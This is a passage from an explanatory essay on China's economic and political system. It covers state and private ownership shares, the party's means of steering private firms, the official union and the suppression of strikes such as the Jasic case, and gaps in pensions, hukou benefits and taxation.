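| Employment | 2017 | 5–16% state | firms under state control | Zhang |
| GDP | 2017 | 23–28% state | firms under state control | Zhang |
| National wealth | 2015 | 30% public | all assets minus debts, including homes and land | Piketty and colleagues |
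| Assets outside finance | end of 2023 | about 40% state | state firms' assets against the census total | Xinhua; National Bureau of Statistics of China |
| Market value of the 100 largest listed companies | mid-2026 | 41% private | private means under 10% state equity | Peterson Institute for International Economics |
| Company equity | 2015 | about 60% state | value of shares in state hands | Piketty and colleagues |
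| Revenue of Chinese companies in the Fortune Global 500 | 2020 | 19% private | private means under 10% state equity | Huang and Véron |
| Financial assets | end of 2023 | about 88% state | state financial firms' assets against the census total | Xinhua; National Bureau of Statistics of China |

The state owns the large, capital-heavy companies and those that supply everyone else with finance, power and transport. Private owners have most of the rest. Lenin said a socialist state should keep the "commanding heights" of the economy, and China's state has kept most of them. But private companies now account for a large share of the country's biggest listed firms, which neither Lenin nor Deng planned for.

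### How the party steers companies it does not own

Owning a company normally means having a claim on its profits and a vote on who runs it. Control means being able to decide what the company does. In a small family firm, the same person has both. In China, ownership and control are often separate, because officials have several ways to influence a company that do not depend on the size of the state's stake.

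Credit is the most general of these means of control. The state owns most of the banks, and Rhodium Group finds that state firms issue 85% of all corporate bonds. A private manufacturer that wants a loan, or urban land for a factory, has to get it from an institution that answers to the government. Officials can therefore steer the company without giving it orders. If the five-year plan favours batteries, a battery maker can borrow more easily than a property developer. Subsidies and tax breaks work the same way. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* finds that this kind of policy now affects almost every major sector. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with the companies that benefit, wrote the report's preface, but other researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions.

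Ministries and local governments also buy stakes in companies through investment funds called guidance funds. They often raise money for these funds from state firms and private investors, and invest it in industries they want to build up. The best known is the chip fund that holds part of SMIC. Local governments have been especially active, and Rhodium Group attributes part of the recent rise in the number of state firms to their minority stakes.

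The Chinese state has also acquired stakes in companies through stock market rescues. When share prices crashed in the summer of 2015, state institutions, chiefly China Securities Finance Corporation and Central Huijin, bought shares across the market and became small shareholders in many private companies. Huang and Véron still list both institutions among the owners of China's largest companies. The state stepped in again in early 2024, when investors including a sovereign wealth fund put 410 billion yuan into mainland shares, according to *Flying High*, an article from the Beijing business school CKGSB. These purchases were meant to hold up prices, and there is little sign that the buyers wanted to run the companies.

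The motive may matter less than the state's legal powers, though. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Chinese Government's Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector* describes what the law professors Li-Wen Lin and Curtis Milhaupt call the state's "super-control rights". A state shareholder with any stake at all can propose appointing or removing directors and senior managers, while an ordinary shareholder needs 3% of a company to nominate a director. The state shareholder can also in effect veto mergers and sales that affect the state's assets, and managers are liable if they cause the state a loss. The Commission advises the US Congress on the security risks of trade with China and has reason to stress them, but these powers are in the statute.

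All these purchases have tied much of the private sector to the state. *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that companies with any state ownership had 61% of all registered capital in 1999 and 85% in 2017. The 85% overstates the state's share because it includes all the capital of companies in which the state owns only a few per cent. *Reassessing the Role of State Ownership in China's Economy*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, draws on the same research and notes that the state has been investing in more companies while its average stake has shrunk.

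Joint ventures also link private owners to the state. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, whose work CSIS summarises, found that 63% of China's 1,000 largest private owners in 2019 had a joint venture with the state. Another 14% had a joint venture with a private owner who had one with the state. The family behind the East Hope conglomerate held at least a tenth of each of 236 companies, 14 of which were joint ventures with state owners. China has 133,000 state firms if only wholly state-owned firms are counted, about 326,000 if firms with majority and controlling state stakes are included, and 3.6 million if every firm linked to the state by some chain of joint ventures is included.

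Entrepreneurs often want ties to the state, since a state partner brings protection and easier access to regulated markets. Companies in which the central government held 10–30% grew 73% faster than purely private ones. Officials may have picked companies that were growing anyway, so the difference does not show that state money caused the growth.

A special management share gives the state powers that an ordinary small stake does not, such as the right to appoint a director. In April 2020 a subsidiary of the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund bought 1% of an affiliate of Weibo, the social media company, and gained the right to appoint one of the affiliate's three directors. In 2021 the state took a similar 1% stake and a board seat in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Officials had discussed such shares since at least 2013, but only a few media and internet companies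 had them when Huang and Véron wrote in 2022. The choice of companies suggests that the shares are meant to help the state oversee what people can read and post. ByteDance also develops AI, so the state's board seat may come to matter for AI as well.

The party also organises inside companies. Any firm with three or more party members must set up a party cell, whoever owns it. In state firms the cell's leaders often sit on the board, and the party appoints the top executives. In private firms the owners choose the managers, and the cell's role varies. It may do little more than hold study sessions and collect dues, or its secretary may be a senior executive who takes part in every important decision.

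A party that can already close down any company may still want cells and 1% stakes because, as the Commission plausibly argues, the government's power over companies often exceeds its knowledge of what they are doing. A regulator can order a platform to delete something only after finding out that it exists, while a director sees the plans beforehand. The political scientists who call the system party-state capitalism treat cells and stakes as central to their case.

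### A private company with a 1% state share

In a hypothetical technology company, the founder and staff own 30%, private and foreign investors own 69%, and a state fund owns a 1% special management share that comes with one of the three board seats. The company has a party cell. This year it pays out 1 billion yuan in profit.

- The founder, staff and investors receive 990 million yuan of the profit, and the state fund receives 10 million. The party cell receives nothing, because it owns nothing. (The state also taxes profits, as it would with any company.)
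- The two private directors can outvote the state's director and appoint the chief executive they want. The fund can put forward its own candidate, and the cell can object to theirs, but neither can impose anyone by a vote.
- The state's director can block a decision alone only if the terms of the special share say so. Regulators can block far more from outside. They can refuse a licence, remove an app from the stores or stop a sale of shares.

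In practice, the state's share of the profit may be even smaller. At Weibo, the fund owns 1% of an affiliate, while the group's outside investors own shares in a different company.

The private owners keep 99% of the money and pick the managers, but the state can still block their decisions. If the fund sold its share, the owners would get another 10 million yuan and the state would lose its board seat, but regulators would keep all their powers. They did not need a shareholder vote to stop Ant Group's share sale.

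State firms are different. Government bodies still own 70% of China Mobile, almost thirty years after its partial privatisation. Most of its profit therefore belongs to the state, though how much of that reaches the public is a separate question about welfare. The party chooses its chief executive, and the outside shareholders can't overrule the party or the state. When a private company does what officials want, the state gets compliance, but most of the earnings still go to the company's owners. Control over technology companies doesn't by itself let the state share out their profits, and a special management share gives it very little power to do so.

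### How much does the party really control?

The Commission goes further, arguing that the usual definitions of state control no longer apply because the government can compel any company to act on its behalf, whoever owns it. If so, ownership figures are of little use in judging how much of the economy the state controls.

China's small and medium-sized firms are private in practice. The 2023 census counted almost 30 million enterprises, plus 88 million self-employed businesses in which 180 million people worked. In 2019, only 3.6 million firms had any ownership link to the state, even counting links through a chain of joint ventures of any length. Most small firms probably have no party cell either. A cell requires three party members, and China has about 100 million members among more than a billion adults, so a workshop with ten staff would have about one on average. Officials could interfere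 with any of these businesses, and local officials sometimes do, to collect fees and fines. But nobody in Beijing decides what a furniture workshop makes or whom it hires, and its survival depends on its sales.

That argument is strong for most of the economy but weak for the companies people usually have in mind, because state stakes, joint ventures and board seats are concentrated in the largest firms and in sectors that officials care about.

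Huang and Véron's answer also covers large companies. They accept that the party is everywhere and insists on getting its way over censorship and the security services' access to data. But they argue that ownership still shapes how a company behaves the rest of the time, because private firms pursue profit much harder than state firms and become more productive as a result. This seems right, and it is compatible with much of what the Commission says, because the Commission is describing what officials could make a company do rather than how companies usually behave.

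A 2019 experiment offers some evidence that state ownership makes a difference even at the margin. Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu worked with a leading Chinese venture capital data provider to survey firms that were looking for investors. On average, the firms disliked investors with ties to the government, especially the central government. They did not much mind ties to local governments below the provincial level, perhaps because they expected those governments to care more about business than politics. If the state controlled every company equally, regardless of who owned it, a state investor would bring no extra political risk and firms would have less reason to avoid one. But the firms may have had other reasons, such as expecting government investors to be slow.

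The effect of party cells is the hardest part to assess, though it is easy to find out whether a company has one. Where the founder is also the party secretary, outsiders cannot tell a decision by the cell from one by management. Managers who know what the party wants may do it before anyone asks, leaving no evidence of pressure. Comparing companies with and without cells does not help much, because those with cells are already larger and more closely supervised. The Commission concedes that it "can be impossible to identify the extent" of the party's influence. It recommended that Congress require American companies with facilities in China to report each year whether they have a party committee and which corporate decisions the committee took part in.

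## Trade unions, strikes and workers' power

The Chinese party's claim that state firms belong to the whole people depends, like Lenin's defence of state capitalism, on workers controlling the state. Owners who can neither instruct nor replace their managers own a company in name only. China has no competitive national elections, so workers would have to get that power mainly through unions and strikes. China bans independent unions, and people who deny that it is communist often cite this, but the ban is weaker evidence for their view than they think.

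### The official union

Chinese law recognises only one union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, and workers may not set up independent ones, according to CECC (2022), the US Congress's commission on human rights in China. The federation has roughly 300 million members, more than any other union body in the world, and senior party officials run it. The *Trade Union Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text in China Daily, 2021) places unions under the party's leadership, calls them a "bridge and bond" between the party and the workers, and makes economic development their central task.

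Suppose 300 people work in a private factory and some of them want a union. They have a legal right to form one, but the union at the next level up must approve it. The members then elect a committee, which works under the higher union's direction. Close relatives of the factory's top managers cannot stand for election. The employer pays 2% of its wage bill towards union funds. It also pays the salary of any full-time chair, a post that workplaces with 200 or more employees may create. A full-time chair therefore depends on the higher union for approval and on the employer for a salary. But the law stops the employer from transferring the chair at will, and it extends a full-time chair's job contract to cover the term of office.

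In practice, many enterprise unions side with management. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that tracked labour disputes for three decades, followed a case at Qiao Feng Technology, a Shenzhen maker of car audio and video systems. In March 2024, workers there saw machines being moved out of the factory and sat down at the gate, because nobody had told them about a move or offered them compensation. Officials stepped in and the company suspended the relocation. The company then dismissed two workers for "deliberately spreading rumors", at the enterprise union's urging. China Labour Bulletin found that the union had not talked to the workers about either the move or the strike.

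### Striking without a right to strike

China's constitutions of 1975 and 1978 listed the freedom to strike, but the 1982 constitution dropped it. In *Debates on Constitutionalism and the Legacies of the Cultural Revolution*, Wu describes the deletion as an attempt to correct the "ultra-leftist anarchy" of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of 1966–76 against supposed capitalists in the party. Workers lost this freedom at the start of the market reforms, when the state still owned most of industry.

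No national law forbids strikes. China Labour Bulletin points out that legislation since 1982 avoids the word "strike" and refers to "shutdowns" and "slowdowns" instead. Article 28 of the Trade Union Law, as published by China Daily, requires the union to present the workers' demands during a stoppage and also to help "restore the normal order of production". The employer must meet "reasonable" demands, but Article 28 does not specify who decides what is reasonable. China Labour Bulletin called bargaining on such terms "collective begging".

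Strikers have little protection against dismissal, and the police can charge their leaders with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence vague enough to cover almost any protest. According to *From Guangdong to BYD workers in Brazil* (Ferrario, 2026), the police usually just contain protests by construction workers seeking back pay, but are much harsher with people who challenge a local government's control of land. The outcomes of wage protests also vary. In Sanya in 2024, police handcuffed and dragged away construction workers who had blocked the entrance of a dental hospital over unpaid wages. That December, staff of the electric-car company Jidu surrounded its senior managers in Shanghai. After a week of protest, they won a promise of their unpaid salaries, plus severance of one month's pay for each year worked and one extra month.

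The official union has occasionally supported strikers. In 2010 workers at a Honda parts plant in Guangdong province went on strike for higher wages. The plant delivered parts just in time, so the strike disrupted Honda's whole supply chain, and workers at other car plants copied it. An interviewee in Green Left's *China's labour movement under fire* recalls that the municipal union eventually supported the bargaining and did not rush to restore order. The strikers won a rise of about a third. However, their employer had money and needed the plant running, whereas 88% of the disputes that China Labour Bulletin recorded in 2024 were about unpaid wages, often at firms that were closing or running out of cash.

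### The Jasic case

In May 2018 workers at Jasic Technology, which makes welding equipment in Shenzhen, began trying to form a union. They complained of low pay, poor conditions and abusive managers. Jasic was a private company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange (Chan, 2018).

Accounts differ on what kind of union the workers wanted. Human Rights in China calls it independent, but Human Rights Watch (2018) describes an autonomous union under the official federation. The difference matters because a union outside the federation would have been illegal from the start. ISHR's *Open letter from global civil society* supports the second account and reports that the workers had followed the law.

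Several of the organisers were beaten by unidentified people that summer and dismissed by the company. When some of the dismissed workers tried to get back into the factory in July, police detained them, and protests followed. On 27 July the police held 30 people for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". According to *China*, an entry in a survey by the International Trade Union Confederation, they were 23 men and seven women, including a student and workers from other factories.

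News of the arrests spread on social media, and dozens of students and recent graduates travelled to Shenzhen from Peking University, Tsinghua and other leading universities. They called themselves Marxists, sang socialist anthems outside the factory and published open letters. Some Maoist groups joined them. On 24 August police in riot gear raided the flat in nearby Huizhou where the supporters were staying. The ITUC says those detained included more than 50 student activists and three workers who were out on bail from the July arrests. In November more student activists disappeared in five cities within three days.

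The detainees also included officials of the trade union, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Human Rights Watch calls on China to free detained labour activists*. About 30 people were still in detention that December. State media, however, said that dismissed workers had acted illegally and violently and that an "unregistered illegal organization" had stirred them up, according to New Politics' *Jasic Workers Fight for Union Rights* (2019).

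Of the 1,745 collective actions that China Labour Bulletin recorded in the year to August 2018, the Jasic case was the only one about organising a union, according to Labor Notes' *Effort to Form Union in China Meets Ferocious Repression*. One case cannot establish a rule, but the response was far harsher than what most wage protesters face. The most likely reason is that the campaign linked workers from several factories with students from several cities, in a network that the party did not lead. The students' Marxism did not protect them and may have made things worse, because they were judging the party by its own doctrine.

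### Who counts the protests now

China publishes no strike statistics, so outsiders collect videos and posts from social media before censors delete them. China Labour Bulletin, which Han Dongfang, a workers' leader in the 1989 protests, founded in 1994, did this until it closed in June 2025 "due to financial difficulties and debt issues" (Taipei Times, 2025). Its last full-year counts were 1,794 incidents in 2023 and 1,509 in 2024. Over 95% of the 2024 incidents involved fewer than 100 people, and only four strikes had more than 1,000. In April 2025, shortly before it closed, it counted 134 incidents, up from 103 a year earlier (China Labour Bulletin, 2025).

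The main count now comes from the China Dissent Monitor, run by Freedom House, a Washington organisation that campaigns for democracy. It covers protests of every kind, so its totals are not comparable with China Labour Bulletin's. *China Dissent Monitor 2025* records 5,343 events in 2025, up from 3,704 in 2024. Workers led 54% of the 1,363 events in the last quarter, or about 740.

The figures for 2026 are lower. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events from April to June, and workers led 24% of them, or about 200. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a November report from Taiwan, gives the latest figures. There were 948 events from July to September, a third fewer than a year earlier, and workers led 44% of them, or about 420.

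The fall in recorded protests does not show that workers are calmer. On 12 February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove posts that incite "negative feelings". Freedom House's preliminary estimate is that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. Wage protests also peak before the Lunar New Year, when migrant workers want to be paid before going home, so more protests are recorded in the last quarter of any year than in the spring. Censorship and the season together could explain most of the fall, but nobody outside the government can check this.

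Funding is another weak point. Freedom House's *Q&A* calls the monitor the only public database of protests in China, and says it stopped operating for part of 2025 after the US government cut foreign aid. Smaller projects fill some of the gaps. The Canada-based project Yesterday documented 50 protests in January 2026, and Workers' Labor Bulletin, a volunteer group, publishes a newsletter every two weeks. The work is dangerous inside China. Haime (2026), in *Keeping China's Labor Misery Off the Record*, reports that police in Guangzhou detained the labour blogger Feng Rui in September 2026, after he and several volunteers had compiled a long report on the previous year's disputes. They released him on bail in October, when China Labor Trends, an independent outlet for labour data, also announced its closure.

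Freedom House (2026) recorded 79% more worker protests against three large state construction companies in 2025 than in 2024, and unpaid wages were a problem there too. Workers whose state employer withholds pay are in much the same position as unpaid workers at private companies, and need help from the same official union.

### What workers do get

The best case for the Chinese system starts with its labour law, which is strict on paper. The Labour Contract Law of 2008 requires employers to provide a written contract within a month of an employee starting work, or pay double wages. After ten years, or two fixed-term contracts, an employee can usually demand a permanent one. Employers need a legal ground to dismiss people and generally owe severance pay, whereas most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. Arbitrators and courts have applied these rules to workers replaced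 by AI.

A worker with a complaint goes to a labour arbitration panel first and can then sue. The union has to support employees who do so, and its county-level federations must provide legal aid. The union can also negotiate a collective contract, subject to approval by the workforce or its elected congress. If the employer breaks the contract, the union can take the employer to arbitration. If an employer ignores the law on wages or safety, the union can ask the local government to intervene.

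China's labour laws are weakly enforced. The share of migrant workers with a signed contract fell from 42.8% in 2009 to 35.1% in 2016, according to official surveys cited in China Labour Bulletin's *What rights do China's workers have under the law?*. Arbitration handles one case at a time and is of little use if the employer has no money left. A union that cannot call a strike also has little leverage in disputes over pay beyond what the law guarantees.

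Platform workers, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, fit badly into rules written for employees. Apps assign them jobs and set their fees and deadlines, and many have no employment contract. Most lack paid leave and sick pay. They have still gone on strike. In *'Workers in China have never truly fallen silent'*, Shlyapnikov interviews activists from Workers' Labor Bulletin, who single out a delivery riders' strike in Shanwei in 2023 and a van drivers' strike in 2022. The activists say such workers can spread an action without sharing a workplace because they are already in touch through chat groups.

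The government has responded with arrests and concessions. In February 2021, Beijing police detained Chen Guojiang, a delivery rider who had built chat groups where thousands of riders shared advice and complaints. An amendment later that year let gig workers join the official federation. China Daily's *Trade unions to boost gig worker protections* (2026) reports that the federation aims to recruit at least 7.5 million gig workers by 2030 under its new five-year plan. The federation also wants platforms to bargain over pay and the algorithms that set it, and promises wider insurance against injuries at work. If this happens, it will be more than most countries' unions have won from platforms, though the plan does not give riders a way to refuse a bad deal together.

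All this rests on the party's claim to represent the workers itself. The preamble to the state constitution, in the USC US-China Institute's text, describes a state "led by the working class". If the working class does lead the state, an independent union has no purpose, because it would only set one group of workers against a state that belongs to all of them. Defenders can add that wages have risen enormously since 1978 without free unions, and that the right to organise has done little for the nine in ten American workers who don't belong to a union.

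Rising wages show that a government can benefit workers, but not that it answers to them. In the winter of 1920–21, even Lenin argued, against Trotsky, that Soviet workers still needed unions to protect them from their own state because it had become bureaucratic. The Chinese Communist Party's claim to represent workers also fits poorly with its membership, since its own statistics class fewer than one in ten members as workers.

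### The labour conventions

China has ratified neither of the two main conventions on unions from the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. Convention 87 gives workers the right to form organisations of their own choosing without prior authorisation, so ratifying it would require China to give up both the federation's monopoly and the rule that a higher union must approve a new one. Convention 98 protects union members from retaliation and promotes collective bargaining. When China ratified the UN covenant on economic and social rights in 2001, it declared that it would apply the article on joining a union of one's choice in line with its Trade Union Law. ITUC puts China among the countries with "no guarantee of rights".

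Ratification is a poor guide to a country's economic system, though. The United States has not ratified the two conventions either. The Soviet Union ratified both in 1956, but in 1978 it confined the miner Vladimir Klebanov in a psychiatric hospital after he had announced an independent union.

### "No free unions, so not communist"

The usual argument from unions is that China is not communist because communism is supposed to put workers in charge, and China jails workers who organise. Whether this argument works depends on which sense of "communist" the speaker means.

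China's ban on independent unions does not show that it isn't communist if "communist" means ruled by a Communist Party or having a Soviet-type command economy, because states that fit those definitions banned them too. China copied its union federation from the Soviet one, which was meant both to protect workers and to mobilise them for production. Poland's communist government recognised the independent union Solidarity in 1980 under pressure from mass strikes, but imposed martial law sixteen months later and then outlawed the union. Communist Poland also jailed Marxists, as China has. It imprisoned Jacek Kuroń and Karol Modzelewski in 1965 for writing that the party bureaucracy had become a ruling class that exploited the workers.

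Capitalist dictatorships have also suppressed free unions. Franco's Spain forced workers and employers into a single state-run organisation and outlawed strikes, and Taiwan's Nationalist Party controlled the unions there under martial law. Both regimes were anti-communist. Communist and capitalist dictatorships are about equally likely to ban free unions, so China's ban is little evidence of which kind it is.

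The ban is strong evidence against the claim that workers hold power in China, and so against the claim that China is socialist as C. L. R. James and his colleagues understood the term. By their reasoning, Mao's China was state capitalist too. This position is consistent, but it rules out the view that China was socialist in this sense until Deng's reforms.

A more interesting version of the argument looks at how much power workers had inside the official system. The sociologist Yueran Zhang argues in *The State and Its Workers* (2026) that before 1989 workers could contest what "socialism" meant, because the party was nominally committed to their status as masters of the country and their factories were public property. Workers in state factories had elected congresses, and Zhang's *The Politics of Workplace Democracy in China's Immediate Post-Mao Era* traces these from 1956 to their revival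 in 1978. In Zhang's account, that kind of politics ended when the government crushed the 1989 movement, in which workers played a large part. The later sales of state factories and mass layoffs would have been harder to carry out if workers had still had that influence.

This fits the evidence better than the simple argument, because independent unions were illegal both before and after 1989, so the ban cannot explain the change. It does not mean that workers ruled in the earlier period. Made in China Journal describes state workers under Mao as having considerable entitlements from a regime that ruled in their name, but few rights they could assert against it.

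Workers who lose their jobs to AI will be in a similar position. The state may give them benefits, but they have no organisation of their own to demand them.

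## Welfare, taxes and inequality

Nearly everyone in China has some public insurance, but what it pays depends on the person's job and where their hukou is registered. In the latest national survey of older people, the median pension was 4,500 yuan a month for retired government staff and 3,000 for retired company staff. For everyone else, mostly farmers, it was 125 yuan, or about $18. Researchers questioned 18,160 people for the survey between 2021 and 2023, according to Caixin's *城乡居民养老金中位数每月125元，过半六旬领取者需劳动维生* (2026).

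### Pensions, health insurance and dibao

China has two main pension schemes. Employers and workers pay into the employees' scheme, which gives larger pensions to people who had higher wages and longer careers. The residents' scheme is for people without formal jobs. They pay in very little, so most of what they receive is a flat "basic pension" from the government. At the end of 2025 the employees' scheme had 547 million members and the residents' scheme 529 million, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). About 188 million people were drawing a residents' pension, according to the civil affairs ministry's bulletin on ageing, *2025年度国家老龄事业发展公报*.

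The central government raised the minimum basic pension by 20 yuan in 2026, to 163 yuan a month. The average residents' pension, including the part funded by people's own contributions, was 287 yuan a month in 2025, compared with 3,498 yuan for urban employees. Both averages come from Pekingnology's *Investing in people, in Rmb20 instalments*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese policy. Few people can live on 287 yuan a month, and Caixin reports that nearly six in ten residents' pensioners in their sixties had farmed or done other work in the past year, compared with about two in ten retired company staff of the same age.

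In *Is China Socialist?* (2023), the economist Xinwen Zhang compares pensions with local incomes. In 2018 the average employee pension equalled about 96% of mean disposable income in the cities, while the average rural pension equalled 12.5% of mean rural income. The same calculation with 2025 averages gives about 74% and 14%. The two employee figures may not cover quite the same retirees, which could explain part of the fall from 96%, but the rural figure has hardly changed.

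Part of the gap arises because benefits in a contributory system depend on what people pay in, and farmers paid in less. Their advocates reply that farmers contributed in other ways. For decades they handed over grain at low prices, paid taxes and supplied labour for roads and reservoirs while the cities industrialised.

Health insurance looks more equal. It covers 1.33 billion people, about 95% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's basic medical insurance covers 1.33 bln people* (2026). But it too has separate schemes for employees and residents, and employees claim far more often. In 2025, the 389 million members of the employees' scheme made 5.49 billion claims, or 14 each, while the 942 million members of the residents' scheme made 3.27 billion, or 3.5 each, according to the 民政部 bulletin. Age does not explain the difference, because about a quarter of the members in each scheme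 are elderly. Many of the employees' claims may be for small sums, but rural people also have worse services to claim for. Economy writes in the Hoover Institution paper that China achieved universal health coverage in 2011 but that its quality in the countryside remained poor.

Unemployment insurance covers 249 million people, about a third of the 725 million in work. Someone without it who loses a job can apply for dibao, the means-tested minimum living allowance, which tops up the income of households below a locally set line. At the end of 2025, dibao reached 5.95 million urban and 33.4 million rural people, together 2.8% of the population.

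In the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, the dibao line for 2026 is 827 yuan a month in towns and 632 in the countryside, according to dbw.cn's *Increasing Benefits for Urban and Rural Residents* (2026). The rural line is in effect the officials' estimate of what a villager needs to get by, and it is almost four times the national minimum pension.

### What hukou does to benefits

Hukou determines which local government is responsible for a person. Suppose a man from a village in Sichuan spends thirty years on building sites in Beijing and never joins the employees' pension scheme. Sichuan, which is poorer than Beijing, will normally pay his pension, and its minimum has been 223 yuan a month since July 2026 (刘 2026, *四川提高城乡居民基础养老金最低标准*). A Beijing resident who never had a formal job gets a basic pension of 998 yuan (Beijing government, *Beijing Raises Its Pension and Minimum Wage Standards*).

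About 180 million migrant workers live away from their home areas. Their children have often had trouble getting into city schools, or have had to return to their home province for entrance exams. In March 2026, the government promised to let more of them take the high school exam where they live, according to the Shanghai government's *Highlights of 2026 Government Work Report* (2026).

IMF (2026), the International Monetary Fund's annual review of China's economy, reports that ten years of hukou reform have improved access to benefits, but that a significant share of city dwellers still lack an urban hukou. Chinese officials told the IMF's staff that they would gradually extend the reforms to larger cities. City governments have little reason to hurry, because they already have the migrants' labour and granting them urban hukou would mostly add to spending on schools, health care and pensions.

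Migrants without local benefits save more in case something goes wrong. The IMF review estimates that giving 100 million of them an urban hukou would raise household consumption by 1% of GDP. Another IMF page, *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (2026), puts the gain at 0.6% for 200 million migrants. The estimates differ too much for either number to deserve much weight, but the claim that consumption would rise is more credible.

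### Social spending and inequality

Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend on average about a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care and other benefits. China's two largest programmes, health insurance and pensions, cost well under half of that. Health insurance paid out 3 trillion yuan in 2025, or 2.1% of GDP. Pensions cost very roughly 5–6% of GDP in 2024, judging by projections in *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China* (Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg, 2026). Adding smaller programmes and direct funding of hospitals would narrow the gap somewhat but not close it.

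China compares better with countries at its own level of income. Mapping Ignorance's *Is China a Socialist country?*, a summary of Naughton's article, puts China's social insurance contributions at 6.8% of GDP in 2015, low by OECD standards but high for a middle-income country. Contributions measure what people pay in, though, and much of this money goes to the employees' schemes.

Household spending makes up an unusually small share of China's GDP, at 39% in 2023 compared with an OECD average of 59%. McMahon (2025) attributes this to households receiving a small share of the gains from growth, which he blames partly on weak pensions and health care. People who expect little state help in old age or illness also have reason to save.

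Before the reforms, China was poor and very equal, with a Gini index of 0.28. (The index is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it.) The index peaked at 0.49 in 2008–09 and then fell slightly. In 2025 the richest fifth of people had an average disposable income of 103,778 yuan and the poorest fifth 10,150 yuan, about ten to one. City dwellers had 2.31 times as much as rural people, a slightly smaller gap than the year before. These figures come from surveys, which tend to miss the very rich in every country.

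Wealth is more concentrated than income. Piketty and colleagues calculated that the richest tenth of Chinese adults held 67% of private wealth in 2015. That was closer to the American figure of 72% than to the French one of about 50%.

### Why taxes redistribute so little

China's top income tax rate is 45%, but in 2019 income tax raised only 6.6% of tax revenue, against 41% in the United States and 28% in Britain, by Xinwen Zhang's calculation, which leaves out social security contributions. One reason is that the first 5,000 yuan of monthly income is exempt. The average migrant worker earned 5,075 yuan a month in 2025 and so owed almost nothing. A tax that most people don't pay can fund large transfers only if the rich pay a great deal. But much of their income comes from capital, which China taxes lightly. It has no inheritance tax and no nationwide annual tax on homes, the main form of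 private wealth.

The state relies much more on value-added tax and other taxes on companies and goods. Taxes on goods weigh more heavily on people who spend most of their income. In 2025 rural households spent 83% of their disposable income and urban ones 63%. A flat tax of 10% on all spending would therefore take 8.3% of the average rural income and 6.3% of the average urban one. (The real system is less simple, since some goods carry lower rates and farmers eat part of what they grow.)

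Tax revenue is also low overall. It was 17.6 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the finance ministry's budget report in People's Daily (2026), which is 12.6% of GDP. General budget revenue, which also includes fees and other income, fell from about 22% of GDP in 2015 to 15.4% in 2025. The general budget is therefore smaller relative to the economy than when Naughton described the state as large and well resourced.

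Local governments have to pay for much of social spending, and for years they covered the shortfall by selling land. Only the state can turn village farmland into building land. Until 2019 the law capped farmers' compensation at 30 times the land's average yearly farm output. A city could buy land at that price, sell it to a developer for far more and spend the difference on roads and industrial parks, so the countryside was subsidising the towns.

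That income has collapsed since the property slump. The *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026) by AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, finds that debt and weak revenue have made many local governments cautious about spending, especially at the lower levels. This matters for pensions because provinces may top up the national minimum from their own funds. In 2026 Sichuan added 10 yuan to the central government's 20.

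Low revenue is only part of the explanation, because the same state spends heavily on industry. The IMF estimates that industrial policy cost about 4% of GDP in 2023, counting grants, tax breaks, and cheap credit and land. Chinese officials think this estimate is too high because it extrapolates from listed companies, which get more support than others. Even half that amount would be large compared with the welfare measures in the 2025 budget. The increases in residents' pensions and health insurance together cost less than 0.1% of GDP, and so did a new subsidy for children under three.

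Officials have usually won promotion by delivering growth, and building a factory raises the growth figures sooner than increasing pensions does. Pekingnology argues that Beijing is willing to spend but distrusts spending that leaves households free to decide what to buy. It will pay people to replace a washing machine, because that also helps the manufacturer. This explanation fits the budget quite well, but even without that distrust, a government worried about the cost of an ageing population might avoid permanent spending commitments.

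### State-firm profits and the social dividend

A government that owns so many companies could, in principle, redistribute income without taxing anyone. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist state pay citizens a "social dividend" from the income of publicly owned property, on top of their wages. The British economist James Meade later adapted the idea to mixed economies, with the state owning shares in companies and dividing the income from them among all citizens. A capitalist country would first have to acquire the shares, perhaps through a one-off levy on private property, while a socialist country moving to markets could keep some of what it already owned.

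China was in the second position, since the state had kept most company equity. But Xinwen Zhang finds no institutional mechanism that gives individuals access to the proceeds. The government has transferred some state-firm shares to the social security funds, but mainly to fill gaps in the pension accounts of state-firm retirees, not those of the people with pensions of 125 yuan. Zhang argues that public property is a feature of state capitalism when the public has neither a say in how the state invests nor a right to the income.

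The sums are modest but worth having. In 2025 the central government moved 240 billion yuan from its budget for state-firm income into its general budget, equal to 0.17% of GDP or about 170 yuan per person. State-controlled industrial companies alone made profits of 2.06 trillion yuan that year, or about 1,460 yuan per person. The transfer and the profits cover different sets of firms, so their ratio is not a payout rate. The state also could not hand out all the profits, because private shareholders own part of these companies and the companies need money to invest.

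Citizens already benefit from state firms through cheap electricity, railways and the taxes the firms pay, as defenders of the present arrangement can point out. But someone who rarely takes a train benefits less than someone who travels every week. A dividend would pay both the same and give every citizen a reason to ask how well the companies are run.

Some Chinese economists want to use state assets to support the rural elderly. Yicai Global's *China Reaffirms Plans to Increase Basic Pension* reports a proposal to transfer more state-owned capital and gradually raise the average payment under the residents' pension to about 600 yuan a month. The money would come from the same source as Lange's social dividend, but only pensioners would receive it.

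### What a higher rural pension would cost

In early 2025 Liu Shijin, a former deputy director of the government's main policy research centre, proposed raising the rural pension to 620 yuan a month, roughly the rural dibao level, within three years. He wanted it to reach 1,000 yuan two years after that, according to Pekingnology's *China's Farmers' Pensions and the Politics of Waiting* (2026).

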